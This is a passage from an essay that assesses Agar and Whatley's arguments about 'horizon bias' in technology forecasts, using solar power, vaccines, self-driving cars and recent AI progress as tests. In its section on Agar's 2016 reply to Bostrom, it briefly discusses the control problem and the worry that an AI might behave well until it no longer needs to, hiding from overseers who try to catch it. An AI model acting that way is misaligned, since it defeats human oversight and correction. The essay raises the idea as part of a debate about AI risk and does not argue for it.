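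Even enthusiasts underestimated how quickly solar power would become cheaper. In *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (2020), the technology writer Ramez Naam found that solar power cost less than half what he had forecast in 2011, and less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2010. *Are we too pessimistic*, by Vatankhah Ghadim et al., compared projections from 40 studies with actual costs and found that they also tended to overestimate the cost of wind power and batteries. According to pv magazine, a few of those studies followed the fall in solar prices up to 2022, but none predicted the plunge after that.

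Forecasters may have had an incentive to be pessimistic. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. Unlike people selling a vision of Mars, who gain from sounding bold, people who build energy models for governments may gain from sounding cautious, which could produce the opposite of horizon bias.

The authors could reasonably reply that solar panels already existed in 2010, so their getting cheaper was normal progress. But this reply narrows the claim. Horizon bias would then apply only to things nobody has yet made, and people might well underestimate how quickly existing things will improve. It also makes the advice to plan around existing technology harder to follow, since a planner in 2010 who assumed that solar panels would not get cheaper would have planned badly.

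The economist Acemoglu (2020) attributes cheap renewable energy to firms' responses to carbon pricing, subsidies and consumer demand. A review of more than 200 articles, described in Carbon Brief, also found that policies to encourage innovation were a clear factor. This supports the view in "How to Think about Progress" that politics matters, but it counts against the idea that hopes for technology crowd politics out, because part of the case for subsidizing expensive solar panels was that they would become cheap.

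COVID-19 vaccines are a less clear counterexample. Early in 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease expert, predicted a vaccine within a year to eighteen months, and regulators authorized the first ones that December. His forecast was, if anything, slightly cautious. But vaccines were a familiar product, and researchers had worked for years on the new method behind some of the COVID-19 vaccines. Agar and Whatley are more interested in how people then began to ask whether the same science would soon cure cancer.

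Their general reply to early successes is that somebody could solve cancer or climate change tomorrow, but this wouldn't make it rational to have expected it. If you buy a lottery ticket and at the same time bid on a mansion you can't afford, nobody will praise your financial judgment even if the ticket wins. The mistake is the bid, and buying the ticket may be harmless. So the reply is an argument against relying on a breakthrough, but not against paying for the research that might produce one.

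The lottery reply works for a single success but not for a long run of them. We know the odds of a lottery before the draw, whereas optimists and skeptics disagree about the odds of a technological breakthrough. If someone's tickets kept winning, we would have to conclude that we had misjudged the lottery's odds. "How to Think about Progress" warns against relying on a biased sample of past experience, but its own examples of cancer and Mars are as selective as solar panels and vaccines, so they can't settle the matter either.

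A fairer test would take all the dated forecasts from one source and count how many came true on time. If about as many technologies arrived early as late, Whatley and Agar would be wrong. The book mentions some suitable forecasts from Prime Movers Lab, a venture capital firm, which expects commercial fusion plants in the 2030s, asteroid mining by the 2040s and some ability to slow or reverse ageing by 2050. Other futurists are harder to check. The book also quotes a 2022 prediction by the Future Today Institute, a consultancy, that synthetic biology will make ageing "a treatable pathology", but the institute gave no date to check it against. Forecasts about AI offer a quicker test, because many of them have already come due.

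### Cooperative experiments

Agar's 2015 proposal for cooperative progress experiments fits the history of solar power better than the 2024 advice does, because it allows for new technology without assuming the technology will work. European support for solar power resembled such an experiment, though nobody set it up as one. Some countries paid high prices for early panels before the rest of the world bought cheaper ones.

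Anderson called the proposal rather utopian in *Library Journal*, but added that a touch of the utopian may suit a compromise between Luddism and radical optimism. Her criticism applies more strongly to some technologies than to others. Countries lose little when a neighbour learns to make cheaper solar panels. But when whoever succeeds first could gain a military or commercial advantage, a government has much less reason to wait for the results of someone else's experiment, or to share its own.

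## What the authors say about AI, and how it has held up

In 2015 Agar wanted societies to try out risky technologies slowly and together, but the following year he argued against slowing research on AI. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had warned that a machine as capable as a person could keep improving itself until it far exceeded human intelligence, and that it might then wipe out humanity in pursuit of its own goals. He wanted to delay human-level AI until researchers had solved the control problem, which is how to ensure that such a machine acts in ways compatible with human interests.

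Agar accepts that nobody has solved the control problem, but he thinks we can rationally expect a solution. He distinguishes unsolved problems that existing trends are on course to solve from those with no such trend. In 2015 the best electric car went 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody could yet build a battery for 600 kilometres, designers only had to continue their existing work to get there, and cars with that range were on sale by 2021. No similar trend points towards a time machine that could bring back a live Tyrannosaurus, so it would be odd to start building cages in preparation.

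He puts the control problem in the same group as batteries because he expects machines to become capable agents gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. He thinks the first machines that make plans will be clumsy, so their makers will notice bad behaviour and rewrite the code. If a computer that studied the causes of cancer formed the goal of causing it, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and someone would notice and stop it.

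Clumsy agents do give themselves away, but correcting them may not teach engineers how to control agents that can foresee getting caught. Bostrom worried that a machine might behave well until it no longer needed to. The comparison with batteries is also too favourable. Engineers can measure a battery's range every year, but Agar points to a trend in what AI can do, not in how well people control it. He was relying on a future technological fix, which he and Whatley later criticized others for doing.

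Agar's next book on the subject, *How to Be Human in the Digital Economy* (2019), is about work. It warns against "a present bias about computers", or judging what computers will do by what they do now. This is close to the opposite of horizon bias. Agar expects AI to take over much of the "mind work" that used to need a human intellect, and he wants two economies in response. Machines would do the work where efficiency matters most, and people would do the work where contact with another mind is part of the point. On his website, Agar says you shouldn't marry a machine or accept a "cyber-barista".

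Alex Beattie, then a doctoral student in media studies, reviewed *How To Be Human In The Digital Economy* for NZ Books. Beattie liked the aim of protecting such jobs but doubted that work is what makes us human. Drivers and hospitality workers who juggle several insecure jobs may find them dehumanizing. Beattie also pointed out that an economy built around sociable jobs would leave out people who do their best work alone. Agar doubts that a universal basic income would be enough, because a flat payment could widen the gap between the owners of machines and the people machines replace.

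Beattie's objections are good, but neither they nor Agar's proposal depends on how fast AI improves. If people want a human nurse because she is human, they will still have that reason when robots become more capable. Of all Agar's writing on AI, this proposal probably depends least on accurate forecasts.

Judging by the published excerpt and chapter titles, AI has a small part in the 2024 book. Agar and colleagues mention it last in a list of technologies, including digital currencies and energy, that excited commentators after the COVID-19 vaccines. They spend longer on the internet. Even if freedom has expanded in some places, they think it is a stretch to credit particular technologies when social and political changes could explain it. In *The Techno-Realist Manifesto*, Agar and Whatley list "AI changes everything" among the claims they distrust, but also count machines that outperform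 chess grandmasters and radiologists among technology's real successes.

### The case against speculative futurism

Whatley and Agar (2025) made their fullest argument about AI in the UnHerd essay. They wrote it while DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the American government, was using AI to look for waste and to replace tens of thousands of federal employees and contractors. They reasoned that a chatbot able to outdo civil servants at any cognitive task would be something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had long said that more data and computing power would be enough to reach AGI. Whatley and Agar replied that its promised arrival had been repeatedly delayed, as had that of the self-driving cars Musk had promised earlier.

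"How to Think about Progress" calls the business of selling visions of the future "speculative futurism". Consultants who sell forecasts need to convince customers that they know more about the future than other people do, and entrepreneurs need to convince investors that their projects are feasible. Each group can then cite the other as support. McGonigal, for example, treats companies working on Mars settlement as evidence that people may one day live there. Forecasters' track records are also hard to check. When someone asked the Future Today Institute for its earlier publications, a spokesperson said it no longer kept past reports.

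Whatley and Agar say that even a very capable AI would have to deal with human biology, where every body and every tumour is different. They think that if it had beliefs about its own prospects, it would share our horizon bias, because it too would plan with a simplified model of the world and run into gaps it hadn't expected. They also say that money spent on ending ageing, colonizing Mars or creating superintelligence doesn't go to education or public health.

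These arguments vary in strength. A seller's financial interest is a good reason to discount his claims, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Whatley and Agar mock the fear of missing out among people who didn't buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. But those people had missed out, because the shares had risen several times over by the time Whatley and Agar wrote. They also ask why Altman would worry about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, if he believed that AGI would make market capitalism obsolete. But someone who believed that would have good reason to care who built AGI first.

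The claim about an AI's own horizon bias is hasty, because a simplified model can leave out shortcuts as well as obstacles, so its errors could go in either direction. On funding, a reader commenting on UnHerd objected that most speculative capital is private. An investor who decides against an AI company will probably buy another investment rather than fund a school. The trade-off is more realistic for governments, so DOGE was a better example for the authors than Mars.

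### What happened to the forecasts

Since the essay appeared, most people's forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

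Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He also calculated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and those numbers turned out to be too low.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has found similarly rapid progress. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 that was about an hour. This length has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold a year before. The results show that AI was improving very quickly just when Whatley and Agar were warning people not to expect too much too soon. But most of METR's tasks involve software, so the results aren't evidence that a model could run a government office.

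These results are hard to reconcile with horizon bias as a cultural propensity. If a culture tends to think technology is closer than it is, the public should have expected AI to improve faster than it did, but people expected slower improvement. The complaint about sellers holds up better, since company leaders erred in the direction that suited them, but Todd thinks you would have done pretty well by taking their "six months" to mean six to eighteen. Someone who dismissed their forecasts as a con, Whatley and Agar's word, would have done much worse.

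Older forecasts fit the essay better. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, records that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. But the site collects only predictions that have failed or are still open, so we can't use it to estimate what share of forecasts gave dates that were too early.

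AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records successes as well as failures. By September it had settled five predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss.

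Whether forecasts are too early or too late seems to depend on who is forecasting and when. Experts' forecasts about AI were far too early in the 1960s and too late in 2025. A general rule that technology is further off than it looks would have helped someone listening to Minsky but misled someone reading the superforecasters.

### Driverless cars, radiologists and cancer

Whatley and Agar are right that Musk kept missing his deadlines for self-driving cars. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. But they don't mention Waymo, Google's sister company, which had been carrying members of the public without a driver since 2020. By the time the essay appeared, Waymo was running paid services in several American cities.

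Waymo's cars have also had the kind of last-mile trouble that Whatley and Agar describe. In May 2025 the company issued a software recall after some of the cars ran into gates and chains. A 2015 prediction that driverless taxis would be common by 2020 would have been wrong, but by 2025 some were in service.

A technology may work but fail to solve the problem people wanted it for, or it may solve the problem without making anyone happier. The forecasts that Todd scored and METR's measurements are mainly about whether capabilities arrive, so they are much less useful for judging whether those capabilities do what their promoters promised.

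One of the main promises of driverless cars was safer roads. Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, and the company's own data showed far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is impressive, but Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. Waymo's total is less than 0.01% of that, too little to have made much difference yet to the number of people hurt on American roads.

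Radiology shows the same gap more clearly. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss, since radiologists have not become obsolete. Yet Agar and Whatley say that machines can outperform radiologists. If both are right, machines became good at reading scans without replacing radiologists, perhaps because the job includes more than reading scans.

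The authors' caution is most reasonable about the promise of curing cancer, although Agar used to be more hopeful. In 2016 he gave the example of CanceRx, a system imagined by the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos that would search vast amounts of patient data for patterns in who gets cancer and which treatments work. Domingos argued that machine learning is needed because every cancer is different. Nine years later, Whatley and Agar gave the uniqueness of every tumour as a reason to doubt that AI would bring a cure soon.

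The two positions are compatible. Agar wrote in 2016 that we shouldn't expect CanceRx to produce a single cure, only a model that keeps improving as new results come in. But the later essay treats variation between tumours only as an obstacle, when it is also what makes AI useful. We can't judge how much longer cancer patients will live from an AI's mathematics score or the length of the software tasks it can complete. For that we need trials, which take years even when a computer finds the drug quickly.

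It is too soon to tell how AI affects happiness, because nobody has yet grown up with today's AI. Agar expects the first users to gain the most, so surveys in the next few years wouldn't refute him if they found that AI made people happier. A better test would be to ask people born in 2025 the same questions once they are adults, although it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes.

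### Whether the doubts apply to the dangers

Whatley and Agar treat predictions of doom and of plenty as two ends of one spectrum and say that neither outcome is impossible. They endorse McGonigal's advice to imagine surprising futures when it leads people to consider risks they have underestimated, but object when the same exercise makes breakthroughs seem more likely.

The psychology they cite doesn't support this difference. If imagining an event in vivid detail makes it seem more probable, that should apply to a machine that kills everyone as much as to one that cures ageing. Their doubts about timing also apply to both, because both require a very powerful AI. If people overestimate how soon that AI will come, they also overestimate how soon the danger will come. Likewise, anyone who thinks AI is arriving faster than expected should expect both the dangers and the benefits sooner.

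There are better reasons for treating risks differently. A cure has to get through many steps between the laboratory and the patient, while one serious failure may be enough to cause a disaster. Precaution also doesn't require a confident forecast. The authors criticize the person who bids on a mansion because he has a lottery ticket, but a homeowner who buys fire insurance isn't predicting a fire. Spending on AI safety could be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely or far away.

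Agar weighed this differently in 2016. He compared AI research to a morning jog, which slightly raises the risk of a heart attack that day but has benefits that make it worth the risk. He thought the chance of extinction was low and that AI could help with cancer, poverty and climate change, so fear of a hostile superintelligence shouldn't delay the research. He was glad that some people worried about it, just as he was glad that some worried about an alien invasion.

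A jogger risks his own life for his own benefit, though, whereas AI developers would be risking everyone's lives. The argument also depends on the benefits being large and reasonably close. If they are as far off as Agar suggested in 2025, people would lose less by waiting while researchers work on the control problem than he assumed in 2016.

Agar was counting on the "very gradual emergence" of capable agents, with plenty of chances to correct the clumsy ones. METR's tasks test roughly the ability that Watson lacked, carrying a plan through many steps. Agar was right that this would come later than the ability to answer questions. But the length of task that models can manage has been growing about tenfold a year, and if that pace continues, engineers will have much less time than he expected to learn from each generation's mistakes.
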